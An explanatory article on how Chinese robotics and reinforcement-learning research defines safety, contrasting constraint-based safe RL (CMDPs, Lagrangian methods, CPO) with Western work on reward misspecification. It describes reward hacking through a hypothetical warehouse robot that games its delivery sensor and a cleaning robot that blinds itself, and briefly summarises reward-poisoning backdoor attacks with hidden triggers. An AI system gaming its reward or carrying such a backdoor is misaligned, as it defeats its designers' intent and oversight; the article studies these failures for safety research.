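# How Chinese academic research in robotics and reinforcement learning frames safety problems

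## What are reward misspecification, safe exploration and robot safety?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a method of training machines by trial and error. The machine tries actions, receives a number that scores each result, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn a high total. Engineers use RL, or want to, for robots, self-driving cars, power grids and industrial plants. Unlike an error in a video game, an error on a factory floor can wreck equipment or hurt someone. Researchers at Chinese universities and institutes publish a lot of work on this problem. This section explains the few terms needed to follow how they frame it, mostly using one imaginary robot as an example.

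### A warehouse robot learns to deliver

Suppose a company wants a wheeled robot with an arm to carry parcels from shelves to a conveyor belt. Nobody writes out its movements in advance. At each moment, cameras and sensors describe the state, meaning where the robot is, what it is holding, and where the racks and people are. The robot then takes an action, such as turning a wheel or closing its gripper, which leads to a new state. The engineers have also written a formula, called the reward function, that returns a number after each action. In this example, it gives one point whenever a sensor under the belt registers a new weight, and zero otherwise. The rule that picks an action for every state is called the policy. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, and training means adjusting that network. *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wang, Wang and Cheng (2023) from the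 China University of Mining and Technology, traces this way of learning to behavioural psychology, where people and animals learn through trial, reward and punishment.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Attack, Defense and Related Security Analysis*, describe the same arrangement as a Markov decision process. It has four parts: the possible states, the possible actions, the rewards, and the probabilities with which one state leads to the next. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return,

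$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward function, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many runs. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes early points count for more than late ones. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point is worth 0.90 after 10 steps and 0.37 after 100. The engineers' formula has no term for speed, forklifts, glassware or people, but discounting still leads the robot to make quick deliveries.

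At the start of training, the policy is close to random. To improve it, the robot has to explore, which means taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict. A common method is to take a random action every so often. Without exploration, the robot would keep using the first route that happened to work.

### Damage, cheating and injury

Safe exploration means trying new actions during learning without causing unacceptable harm. A robot in its first week might drive into a rack at full speed because it has not yet learned that this is bad. This can happen even if the reward function is sound, because the harm comes from the learning process. Engineers often hand-write an override to prevent such harm. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) give the example of a robot helicopter that ignores its learned policy and climbs whenever it comes too close to the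 ground. They argue that this works as long as only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, but they doubt that anyone could list every possible failure for a machine that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation. They also point out that more sophisticated exploration can be more dangerous than random actions, since a machine that follows a bad plan consistently gets further with it.

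A month later the racks are safe, but the robot has found a trick. If it lifts a parcel off the belt and sets it down again, the sensor registers a new weight. A real delivery takes a minute and the trick takes four seconds, so the robot earns points fifteen times as fast with the trick while the orders pile up. Reward misspecification is the mismatch between the engineers' formula and what they wanted, and reward hacking is the behaviour that exploits that mismatch. The two terms are worth separating because a formula can be wrong for years before any machine is quick enough, or has explored enough, to exploit the error.

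A misspecified reward can also lead to harm when the agent does nothing that looks like cheating. For example, a reward based only on deliveries includes no penalty for knocking over a ladder in the way. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) illustrates this with a small test, modelled on the box-pushing game Sokoban, in which an agent can earn its full reward and still perform badly. The agent earns reward only for reaching a goal. A separate performance score, which represents what the designers want, counts that reward but deducts 5 points if the agent leaves a box against a wall and 10 if it leaves the box in a corner, where the box is permanently stuck.

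The third kind of problem can arise after training, even when the reward function is good and the policy behaves well. A brake might fail, an intruder might tamper with the camera image, or a robot might misunderstand a worker who says "put it over there" and swing a crate towards a colleague. Robot safety, in the ordinary engineering sense, means preventing injury whatever its cause. Wang and colleagues mention two examples, a surgical robot that drifts off its planned position during an operation on the brain or heart, and a car that fails to avoid a hazard on the road. Chen and colleagues focus on attackers, who can interfere with the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions or the policy itself. Tampering with the rewards partly overlaps with reward misspecification, because the attacker creates a misspecified reward on purpose.

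These problems differ more in their remedies than in the accidents they cause. A better reward formula will not stop the robot from hitting racks while it learns. Even a flawless collision-avoidance system will not prevent the belt trick, because the robot will still lift and replace the same parcel all day while handling it gently and keeping a safe distance from people.

### When does a shortcut count as reward hacking?

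Researchers have found reward hacking hard to define. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) offered the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare a proxy reward, the formula the machine optimises, with a true reward that captures what the designers want. The proxy is unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return.

This is a very strong demand if the agent may follow any stochastic policy, meaning one that may choose among actions with any probabilities. Unless the two rewards rank every policy alike, the proxy can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and an agent can learn nothing from a constant reward. This is because a policy's expected return depends linearly on how often the policy visits each combination of state and action, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of visit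 frequencies. If the two directions differ, some change of policy raises the expected return under one reward and lowers it under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist for a finite set of policies.

If nearly every imperfect reward is hackable, calling a reward hackable does little to identify the dangerous ones. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore defines hacking relative to a base policy, which is an existing way of doing the task. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy achieves less true reward than the base policy does. In the paper's driving example, the base policy is typical human driving.

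The two definitions give different results in the warehouse example. Suppose the company's old control program delivers 40 parcels an hour, and every weight on the belt is a real delivery. One learned policy makes 45 deliveries, spends the remaining quarter of an hour on the trick, and scores 270 points. Another makes 5 deliveries and scores 830. Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, the policy with 5 deliveries is reward hacking, but the policy with 45 is not, because it beats the old program. Under the 2022 definition, the formula is hackable whichever policy the robot learns, because moving from 270 points to 830 means 40 fewer deliveries. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the *Correlated Proxies* definition the less strict of the two, and adopts it to prove that its own corrected rewards are not hackable. This newer definition seems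 more useful for a robot with a proven predecessor, but it helps less where no acceptable baseline exists.

### The five problems of 2016, and alignment

Much Western work on these failures started from the list in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper focuses on accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from poor design, and it illustrates each problem with a robot that cleans an office.

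| Problem | What goes wrong | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective covers the task and leaves out everything around it | Knocks over a vase because that is faster |
| Reward hacking | An easy solution earns the reward and defeats its purpose | Disables its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | The proper check on behaviour costs too much to apply often | Must tell litter from lost property when it can rarely ask anyone |
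| Safe exploration | Trial actions do harm during learning | Puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | Conditions in use differ from those in training | Uses its office cleaning methods on a factory floor |

Amodei and colleagues sorted the five problems by where the process breaks down. Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective. Oversight becomes a problem when the designers have the right objective, or at least a way to judge behaviour by it, but consulting it often is impractical. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift can occur even with a correct objective, if the system learns from too little or badly chosen experience. Safe exploration already had a sizable literature in 2016. They called it "arguably the most studied" of the five and found much less earlier work on side effects and reward hacking. They expected all five to matter more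 as machines gained autonomy, because a program that only makes recommendations can do limited harm, whereas one that controls an industrial process can do harm that people may be unable to correct.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses the 2016 paper's list to explain the dangers of AI, with the example of a household robot that may drop a towel over itself to stop seeing the mess. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the 2016 paper as the point where an older, philosophical worry about machines far more intelligent than people became a technical research agenda. The 2016 paper itself did not rely on that worry and argued that accidents could be discussed productively without extreme scenarios.

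Alignment, one of the lines of research that grew out of this agenda, means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. The belt trick is clearly a failure of alignment, a broken brake is not, and a robot that hits a rack while learning the right task is a doubtful case. The definition doesn't settle whose intentions count. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while researchers in AI ethics ask whose values and interests the objective represents. A warehouse robot that meets its owner's targets may be aligned with the owner but endanger the packers who have to keep up with it.

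### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, meaning protection against accidents, and security, meaning protection against attackers. A Chinese author can rely on context to distinguish them, but a translator has to choose one, and that choice can mislead English readers.

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2024) is a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) of a draft Chinese national standard for generative AI. The Chinese drafters' English title uses the phrase "security requirements", but CSET wrote "safety" in most places because it judged the text to be mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems. The translation still mixes the two words, and its chapter on "training data security" opens with a section on "data source safety". The standard also uses the Chinese term more broadly than either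 English word. Its appendix of 31 risks starts with content that violates "socialist core values", which few robot engineers would consider a safety or security problem.

A text about AI "security", a word that suggests hackers and stolen data, can also cover the physical safety of robots. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), from a project at Stanford University, presents excerpts from a Chinese think tank's "Artificial Intelligence Security White Paper". Under "security implications", the excerpts include Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the science fiction rules that forbid robots to harm people.

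Technical papers also use *anquan* for both safety and security. Wang and colleagues use it for safe RL, the field that seeks high reward within safety limits and usually states its problem as a constrained Markov decision process. Twenty months earlier, in the same journal, Chen and colleagues used it for defence against attackers, and their English abstract uses "security" nearly throughout, then "safety" in its last sentence. A 2019 paper by Zhu Fei and colleagues in the *Chinese Journal of Computers* has "secure deep reinforcement learning method" in its English title, but the method, as Wang and colleagues summarise it, steers a learning agent away from dangerous states and involves no attacker. A search of English titles for "safe reinforcement learning" would miss this paper, and a count of "secure" papers would wrongly class it as security research. The neighbouring Chinese words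 are a better guide. *Gongfang* (攻防, attack and defence) points to security, while *yueshu* (约束, constraint) and *tansuo* (探索, exploration) usually point to safety.

Engineers at mainland Chinese universities who try to make a learning machine *anquan* may have any of four failures in mind: damage during exploration, exploitation of a misspecified reward, injury to people, or a machine that pursues a goal its makers never intended. It is an open question how far their concerns differ from those of Western alignment researchers. If control engineers in Munich or Michigan share the Chinese engineers' concerns, the difference has more to do with discipline than country. Cooperation depends on the answers, because research groups that face the same problem can share tests and methods for it, while groups that share only a word will misunderstand each other.

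## What do Chinese journals and theses count as a safety problem?

In September 2023, Wang and colleagues published a 23-page survey of safe RL in *Acta Automatica Sinica*, a Chinese-language journal of automation and control. It covers methods, test platforms and applications. The three authors, who all work in a school of information and control engineering, begin by pointing out that an agent controlling a real machine can't learn by crashing over and over, as it can in a simulator.

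Wang and colleagues take their definition of safe RL from a 2015 survey by Javier García and Fernando Fernández, two researchers in Madrid. In its short form, safe RL is RL that takes account of safety or risk. Wang and colleagues expand this into a process that maximises long-term reward while maintaining reasonable performance and meeting certain safety constraints, during learning or in use. For example, a company with a warehouse robot would keep parcel delivery as the goal and add a limit on collisions. The definition does not cover whether the reward describes the job the company wants done.

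### Safety as a limit on a given task

Wang and colleagues express the limit through a cost function, a second score that measures danger or damage. How strict the limit is depends on the application. In driving, it usually has to hold at every moment. For walking robots, oil pumps and power grids, researchers more often limit the expected total cost, which allows occasional breaches. For some robot arms, they limit the probability that the arm reaches an unsafe state.

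The survey has three classes of method, which differ in what the engineer changes.

| Class | What the engineer does | Safe during learning? | Safe in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the learning process | Restricts exploration, with the help of a model of the environment, human knowledge or neither | Yes | Yes |
| Changing the learning objective | Builds the cost into what the agent optimises | Depends on the method | Yes |
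| Offline RL | Trains the agent on recorded data only | Yes | Usually not |

The answer in the third column for a changed objective depends on how the engineer builds in the cost. Lagrangian methods turn the limit into a penalty and adjust its weight during training, so the agent may break the limit many times before the weight is right. Trust-region methods keep each change to the policy small and are meant to keep the agent within the limit throughout training. Wang and colleagues mark trust-region methods as safe during learning. That is generous, since they also concede that these methods rely on approximations and only come close to satisfying the constraints.

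Wang and colleagues count offline RL as safe RL, although only one of the offline algorithms they review has a safety constraint. They include the rest because a robot that learns from recordings cannot hit anything while it learns. They say plainly that these algorithms do not guarantee safety once the robot starts moving.

The survey covers five fields of application, and what counts as damage differs in each. In autonomous driving, it is a collision with a merging car or a pedestrian, or a car that leaves its lane. In robotics, it is often a fall. One project on robot arms treats excessive contact force as the danger, because an arm that wipes a surface can't avoid contact. In industrial process control, a chemical reactor must stay within its operating limits, and one controller in the survey keeps it there with 99% probability in simulation. In power systems, the grid must stay inside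 a region that its operators have defined as safe, because leaving it can cause a large blackout. The medical examples include surgical robots and a navigation system that steers travellers around areas with many COVID-19 cases.

Many of these examples exist only in simulation. An exception is a system that controls combustion in coal-fired power stations, which its developers tested at four large plants in China. They used offline RL with a penalty for breaching safety limits, and reported more efficient combustion and lower emissions.

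In nearly all of these cases, an engineer, a doctor or a grid operator can describe the damage before training starts. An advantage of the approach is that the company with the warehouse robot only has to decide how many collisions it will tolerate. If it put parcels and collisions into a single reward formula, it would have to decide how many parcels are worth one collision. The approach is weaker where nobody has thought of the damage yet, or where the problem is the goal itself.

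### Where a wrong goal fits in

Wang and colleagues do mention wrong goals at the start of their section on changing the learning objective. They write that ordinary RL leaves risk and loss out of its objective, that an agent will do the right thing only if the objective accurately matches the function people want, and that a badly designed objective may well lead to safety problems. A Western paper on reward misspecification could easily make the same points. But Wang and colleagues spend only a few sentences on them before turning to the constrained Markov decision process and the mathematical difficulty of solving it, in effect treating a wrong objective as one that lacks a cost.

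This treatment works for some wrong objectives. For example, a cost for toppling ladders would make the warehouse robot steer around ladders. It works less well for the belt trick. Engineers could attach a cost to lifting parcels off the belt, but they would have to know about the trick first, and the robot might then find another.

Wang and colleagues also don't include *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* among the 123 works they cite, or discuss its full list of problems. They do cite the paper that introduced Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of simulated robot tasks for testing safe exploration, and they describe the platform in detail. Dario Amodei, the first author of *Concrete Problems*, is one of that paper's three authors, so Wang and colleagues knew at least some of this group's work.

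The survey draws on an international literature, so lack of access to Western research cannot explain why it doesn't cite *Concrete Problems*. Only seven of its 123 references are to articles in Chinese, and three of those concern other subjects, among them a method for predicting breast cancer genes. Many of the English-language papers have Chinese authors, so the count doesn't measure nationality. The missing reference is still weak evidence, because *Concrete Problems* has no algorithm to compare with the others, and a Western survey of the same algorithms could leave it out for that reason.

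Some concerns of alignment research appear in the survey under other names. For example, Wang and colleagues describe a method in which a person watches the agent and stops dangerous actions until a trained program can take over. They object that in a complex environment the person might have to do this for more than a year. Amodei and colleagues would call this a scalable oversight problem. Wang and colleagues present it as a drawback of one family of methods and don't give it its own heading.

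Inverse RL, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, is another example. Alignment researchers value it as a way to learn what people want when nobody can write it down. Wang and colleagues mention it among their three directions for future research, as a way to make safety assessments more accurate by adding information about environmental safety to the agent's data. They say it might also help to split a task into parts with separate safety limits, or to gather safety information from several environments.

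The remaining two proposed directions are also technical. One is to encode safety constraints with attention-based networks, the kind behind modern language models. The other is to add constraints to offline RL so that a policy that was harmless during training stays safe afterwards. All of the proposals would help a machine stay within its limits, but none addresses how engineers should choose those limits or notice that a reward is wrong.

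### How other safe RL surveys draw the boundary

*Safe reinforcement learning and its applications in robotics* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), another Chinese-language survey, appeared three months later in *Control Theory and Applications*. It comes from the National University of Defense Technology, a military university, and concentrates on whether the methods suit robots, mainly ground vehicles and drones. Its abstract lists constrained policy optimisation, control barrier functions, safety filters and adversarial training. A control barrier function defines a boundary around the safe states, and a safety filter checks each action before the machine carries it out.

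Adversarial training, one of the items on that list, can address both accidents and attacks. In a well-known version by Lerrel Pinto and colleagues, a second agent disturbs a robot during training so that the robot learns to cope. Zhang and colleagues count adversarial training as safe RL, while Chen and colleagues, in their survey of attacks and defences, present Pinto's method as a defence. It can prepare a drone for a gust of wind or for an enemy, so its classification depends largely on which of these the researcher is worried about.

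Two English-language surveys published in 2025 by researchers at Chinese universities define safety, one more narrowly than the other. The narrower definition is in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraints*, a conference paper from the Harbin Institute of Technology. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025) write that safety "is also known as constraint satisfaction". They want constraints to hold throughout training, even at every time step, and they divide constraints into soft, hard and hybrid forms. If safety means only satisfying constraints, the belt trick is safe. Few alignment researchers would accept that conclusion, although many control engineers might reply that the robot is useless but not dangerous.

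*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods in Robotics*, by Xie at Hunan University, comes closer to the problem of faulty rewards. Xie observes that a reward may push an agent towards actions that earn high reward but carry high risk or change the environment drastically. Xie treats this as a conflict between two sound goals, reward and safety, which the agent has to balance reasonably. On this view the engineer needs a better method of trading them off, and Xie reviews three families of such methods, based on control theory, formal verification and constrained optimisation. An alignment researcher would probably conclude instead that the reward is wrong and that someone has to find out what people really want.

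Xie prefers constrained optimisation, partly because control theory usually needs an accurate model of the machine and formal verification needs someone to specify the safe states in advance. The evidence is a published comparison of four algorithms on OmniSafe, a software platform for safe RL, using a simulated one-legged hopper and a four-legged robot. Each step on which a robot exceeds a set speed adds a cost of 1. Xie reports that the newest algorithm, PCRPO, earned more reward than the other three on the hopper task while keeping to the limit.

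Xie criticises tests that use a speed limit as the measure of safety, because a real robot also has to avoid overheating its motors, straining its joints and harming its surroundings. Xie proposes a layered assessment that also measures the condition of the equipment, risk prediction, tolerance of disturbances and recovery from emergencies, while the robot's task stays fixed.

Xie also relies on an earlier overview, *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022). Its authors worked in Munich, Beijing, Shanghai and London, so it can't be classed as either Chinese or Western. Safe RL had such mixed teams from early on, and a Chinese survey may have taken its categories from one of them.

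### Attackers and worn-out equipment

*Anquan* has other technical meanings in the same journals. Chen and colleagues, writing about attackers, describe a contest between two simulated players in which one falls to the ground. Its opponent has never seen this behaviour and responds so poorly that the fallen player wins about 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a player that fights normally. The opponent has not malfunctioned, and it may never have violated a safety limit in training.

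Chen and colleagues' survey gives more space to faulty rewards than the one on safe RL does. One attack it describes hides a trigger in 0.025% of the training data and changes the corresponding rewards. The agent behaves normally until the trigger appears, then does what the attacker wants. Another attack reverses the sign of 5% of the stored rewards, though the agent recovers if training continues long enough. The survey also describes a defence against rewards distorted by a broken sensor, in which the agent learns from corrected estimates of the true values.

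In these cases, someone wrote a suitable reward and an attacker or a fault later corrupted it. This makes the problem easier to define, because the defender knows, at least in principle, what the correct reward would be. When the designers wrote the wrong formula, there is no correct version to restore. Chinese RL research does deal with wrong rewards, but in this survey the error comes from outside the design.

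*Real-time Safety Assessment Techniques of Dynamic Systems* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses yet another definition of safety, taken from a 2012 Chinese military standard. All five authors are at Tsinghua University, and one also holds a post at Shandong University of Science and Technology. Under the standard, safety is the ability of equipment to avoid causing injury or death, damage to equipment, loss of property, or danger to health and the environment. The paper distinguishes this from reliability, the ability to do a job for a set time without failing, so a delivery robot that stops in an empty aisle is unreliable but may still be safe.

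Real-time safety assessment uses measurements from a system in operation, such as a dam, railway, power grid, nuclear plant or spacecraft, to judge how safe it is at that moment. Traditional safety assessment takes place mainly at the design stage. One example of real-time assessment assigns safety levels to a deep-sea submersible under different threats. None of this requires a learning agent with a reward. The danger lies in the state of the equipment and its environment, and the assessment serves as a warning to whoever is in charge.

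This field nevertheless shares some mathematics with safe RL. He and colleagues cite several papers on barrier functions, including one that uses them for safe RL. An automation researcher can thus move from monitoring a power station to training a robot and still think of safety as keeping the system within a region of acceptable states. This probably explains some of the priorities in *Acta Automatica Sinica*, which published the surveys by He, Chen and Wang.

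### From surveys to single projects

In *Knowledge-driven Efficient Safe Critic Learning Control for Nonlinear Systems*, published in the August 2026 issue of the same journal, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) treat a controller as safe if it keeps the system's state within set limits. They use a barrier function to turn the problem into one without explicit limits. Their algorithm also reuses knowledge from earlier tasks to learn faster, and the influence of that knowledge fades so that it doesn't make the final result worse. They prove that the algorithm converges and test it in two numerical simulations.

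Chen, Cui and Wang (2024) take a similar approach to a two-joint robot arm in *Safety Optimal Tracking Control Algorithm and Robot Arm Simulation*. They add a barrier function, weighted by a coefficient, to the formula that evaluates the arm's performance. In simulation, the tip of the arm stays in the safe region and still follows its target well. Their laboratory is at China Jiliang University in Hangzhou, and the article appeared in *Acta Armamentarii*, a Chinese journal of weapons engineering.

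*Safe-DRL*, by Yang, Li and colleagues at the Beijing Institute of Technology and the China North Vehicle Research Institute, treats unpredictable behaviour as the safety problem. Even after training, the neural network controlling an unmanned vehicle may choose a strange action on the road, so a second network assesses the action before the vehicle carries it out. This is closer to what Western researchers call robustness, since the vehicle may have learned the right task and still fail at it.

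Judging by their titles, other papers apply the same approach more widely. *Deep-stall recovery control based on safety-constrained reinforcement learning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) deals with aircraft that have lost lift and no longer respond properly to the controls. The team is from Hong Kong, Nanjing and Xi'an. *Optimization Strategy for Safety Reinforcement Learning Guided by Ontology* (Hao, Yao and Ye, 2025) combines safe RL with an ontology, a structured description of concepts and how they relate. Hao and Ye are at Jilin University, and Yao belongs to a unit of the People's Liberation Army.

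The title of Gan's (2022) master's thesis at the Graduate School of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, *面向安全性的强化学习姿态控制算法研究* ("Research on safety-oriented reinforcement learning algorithms for attitude control"), attaches safety to a control task, as most of the articles do. Attitude here means the orientation of a craft, probably a satellite, since the thesis comes from a laboratory for space-based information systems. One master's thesis is not enough to show what Chinese supervisors set their students, and doctoral theses might look quite different.

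The six surveys, five articles and one thesis discussed here are a tiny part of what Chinese institutions publish on machine learning and robots. Most of them come from automation, control or vehicle engineering, where one would expect safety to mean staying within limits. Military institutions, journals and standards also recur, which may reflect how these works were selected more than the field as a whole. Titles and abstracts cover an article's main problem and leave out its side issues, so the absence of reward hacking from an abstract proves little. The evidence supports the conclusion that staying within limits is an established and common meaning of safety in Chinese control research, but it cannot show how rare other meanings are.

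### The five Western problems in a software manual

One clear counterexample is the documentation of DI-engine, an open-source RL toolkit, whose page on safe RL opens with the five problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in the same order. The English page looks like a translation from Chinese. It contains a Chinese full stop, uses "classic jobs" where an English writer would put "classic work", and switches between "safe" and "secure" reinforcement learning, both possible translations of *anquan*.

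It is unclear who wrote the page, and a software manual is weaker evidence about university research than a journal article. But programmers use manuals to build things, and this one presents the five problems as the usual dangers of RL training and does not describe them as foreign or speculative. At least some Chinese-speaking developers seem to see the Western list as an ordinary introduction to their subject.

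The rest of the page is much more like the journal surveys. A second list of five covers safe policies, the amount of training data, applications, benchmarks and future challenges, and probably comes from the review by Gu and colleagues. The page then introduces the constrained Markov decision process as the standard model and devotes most of its space to ways of solving it. Its illustration, from Safety Gym, shows a red car trained only on reward driving straight to its target, crossing a trap on the ground and pushing obstacles out of its way.

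A cost for traps and collisions would solve the problem with that car, but not all five problems on the opening list. Limits on cost can reduce side effects that the designers have thought of and make exploration less harmful. They don't prevent reward hacking, and the cost function may itself be wrong. They don't solve scalable oversight either, because the model requires a cost for every action, which some sensor or person has to supply. A robot that stays within a limit in training may also exceed it when conditions change.

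The DI-engine page returns to some of these questions only under future research. It suggests that information theory may help with uncertain reward signals, and that robots could learn human preferences by interacting with non-experts.

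## How is safety turned into a mathematical constraint?

The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which the DI-engine manual presents as its standard model, adds a cost function $c$ and a limit $d$ to an ordinary Markov decision process. The policy should earn as much reward as it can while its cost stays within the limit. Researchers usually credit the model to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, so it did not originate in China. Wang and colleagues write the problem as

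$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi_c}J(\pi)$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return and $\Pi_c$ is the set of policies that respect the limit. Most of the disagreement in the field is about which policies belong in that set.

### Three kinds of limit

The strictest version applies at every step:

$$c(s_t,a_t)\le d\quad\text{for every }t$$

A looser version applies to the expected total cost, which discounts and averages costs just as the return does with rewards:

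$$J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d$$

A limit can also apply to the probability that a run goes wrong. In the form that Gu and colleagues give, the total cost of a run must stay within the limit with at least a probability $\eta$, such as 0.9:

$$P\left(\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\le d\right)\ge\eta$$

Wang and colleagues point out that a limit at every step usually requires a model of the machine, because the agent must predict what an action will do before taking it. An agent can estimate its expected total cost from experience alone, which is probably why so many algorithms limit that instead. This kind of limit can also cap the probability of an unsafe event if programmers set the cost to 1 for an unsafe event and 0 otherwise, and stop the run at the first one. Each run's total cost is then 0 or 1, so the average cost, leaving discounting aside, is the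 share of runs with an unsafe event.

### A fast policy and a slow one

Suppose the warehouse robot has two policies for a shift. The fast policy earns 10 points and brings the robot too close to a person 4 times every shift. The slow policy earns 6 points and has 1 such close call every shift. The cost is the number of close calls, and the company allows an average of 2 per shift. The example uses no discounting.

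The fast policy breaks the limit, and the slow one leaves part of it unused. If the robot uses the fast policy in a share $p$ of its shifts, the expected cost is $4p+1(1-p)=1+3p$. This reaches the limit of 2 when $p$ is one third, and the expected reward is then $6+4/3$, or about 7.33. One third is the best share because a larger one would break the limit and a smaller one would lower the expected reward.

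The fast policy earns 4 more points than the slow one but has 3 more close calls, a gain of 4/3 of a point per extra close call. This ratio is the Lagrange multiplier, written $\lambda$. It also measures how much reward a looser limit would add. If the company allowed 3 close calls, the best expected reward would rise by 1.33, to 8.67.

The robot averages exactly the limit of 2 close calls per shift, but two shifts in three have 1 and the rest have 4, twice the limit. The slow shifts do not protect the packers who work during a fast one. If the company instead required 90% of shifts to stay within 2 close calls, the robot could drive fast in only one shift in ten and would earn 6.4. If it banned close calls at every moment, neither policy would comply, and the engineers would need to find a third. An average limit suits harms that accumulate, such as wear on a gearbox, but it suits collisions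 badly.

### Putting a price on cost

The Lagrangian method replaces the limit with a price. It looks for a balance between a policy that maximises the following expression and a multiplier that minimises it:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;J(\pi)-\lambda\left(J_c(\pi)-d\right)$$

In practice, the algorithm trains the policy on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, then raises $\lambda$ if the measured cost is over the limit and lowers it if the cost is under. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that this penalized problem has the same optimal value as the original. But in the warehouse example, when $\lambda$ is 4/3, the fast and slow policies both score 4.67, so training doesn't favor either one.

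That tie can keep training from settling on one policy. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at zero and changes by a tenth of the gap between cost and limit after each round of training. At first the robot drives fast and the cost is 2 over the limit, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.2 each round and reaches 1.4 after seven rounds. The slow policy then scores higher, 4.6 to 4.4. Its cost is 1 under the limit, so $\lambda$ drops to 1.3, where the fast policy scores higher again, 4.8 to 4.7. From then on the robot keeps alternating between one fast round and two slow ones.

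Averaged over many rounds, this is the right answer, since the robot drives fast a third of the time. But the method never settles on one policy with a cost of 2, and the cost was double the limit for the first seven rounds. In practice, the policy is a neural network that changes gradually, so the swings are smoother, but both faults remain. Yang and colleagues explain that the method guarantees a result only at the end of training, not for the policies along the way. Wang and colleagues add that results depend heavily on the starting value of $\lambda$ and on how fast it changes. The method is also slow in principle, because each new value of $\lambda$ creates a new RL problem.

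This kind of oscillation, familiar to control engineers, occurs because the multiplier is a running total of past violations. It stays high long after the violations have stopped, much as a heater that responds to the last hour's temperatures will overheat a room. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, mention a remedy borrowed from industrial controllers, in which the multiplier also responds to the current violation and its trend. Yang and colleagues accept that this reduces the swings but point out that it still doesn't guarantee that the intermediate policies are safe.

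### Small steps within the limit

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, tries to respect the limit at each update. It is a trust-region method, and it keeps each change small because an estimate made from the current policy's behaviour is only reliable for similar policies. Each update has four steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy $\pi_k$ and estimates the policy's cost.
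2. The algorithm estimates how small changes $\Delta\theta$ to the network's parameters would affect reward and cost. The vectors $g$ and $b$ hold these effects.
3. It looks for the change that promises the most reward, subject to the cost limit and a cap on how much the behaviour may change:

$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\;g^{\top}\Delta\theta\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k)-d+b^{\top}\Delta\theta\le 0,\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^{\top}H\Delta\theta\le\delta$$

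4. It checks the result, and shrinks the change if the new policy appears to break the limit.

The matrix $H$ relates changes in the parameters to changes in behaviour, and $\delta$ sets the size of the trust region. For a network with many parameters, $H$ is too large to invert directly, so the algorithm must also approximate that step.

CPO can fail at the start of training. If the robot's policy has a cost of 4, the limit is 2, and the trust region allows the cost to fall by at most 0.5 per update, no permitted update satisfies the limit, so step 3 has no solution. CPO then ignores the reward and only reduces the cost, which would take at least four updates here. Yang and colleagues argue that this happens often, because a new policy is close to random and rarely safe, and that it makes training inefficient and behaviour overcautious.

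Even when step 3 has a solution, it relies on a straight-line estimate of a curved function. *CSPO* (2026), a more recent algorithm of the same type, includes a formula for the error. If the largest permitted step has size $\varepsilon$, the intended change in cost is proportional to $\varepsilon$ and the error to $\varepsilon^2$. Halving the step therefore halves the intended change but cuts the error to a quarter. After a violation, CSPO requires only that the excess cost shrink to a fraction $\sigma$ of its present size. With $\sigma=0.75$, the target for the robot with an excess of 2 would be 1.5, which a single update can reach.

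In the earlier tests by Yang and colleagues on four simulated control tasks, CPO kept a pendulum and a small drone within their limits in every episode, but broke the limit in every episode of a task where a car has to stay in its lane.

### From which states is safety possible?

Much of the Chinese work that departs from the standard CMDP comes from Li Shengbo's group at Tsinghua University's School of Vehicle and Mobility. A joint research centre with Toyota has supported part of the group's work. Its members think about safety mainly in terms of cars, which can still crash even if they keep a safe distance on average.

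Ma and colleagues use emergency braking as their example. A car that can slow down by at most 5 metres per second every second needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop from a speed $v$. At 20 metres per second, that is 40 metres, so the car can avoid an obstacle 50 metres away if it brakes properly, but it will hit one 30 metres away whatever it does. They call a state feasible if some policy can keep the car safe from there, and infeasible if none can. A limit on the average over all starting states does not separate the two. A policy can meet this limit even if the car crashes from a state where braking would have worked, as long as the average stays within the limit.

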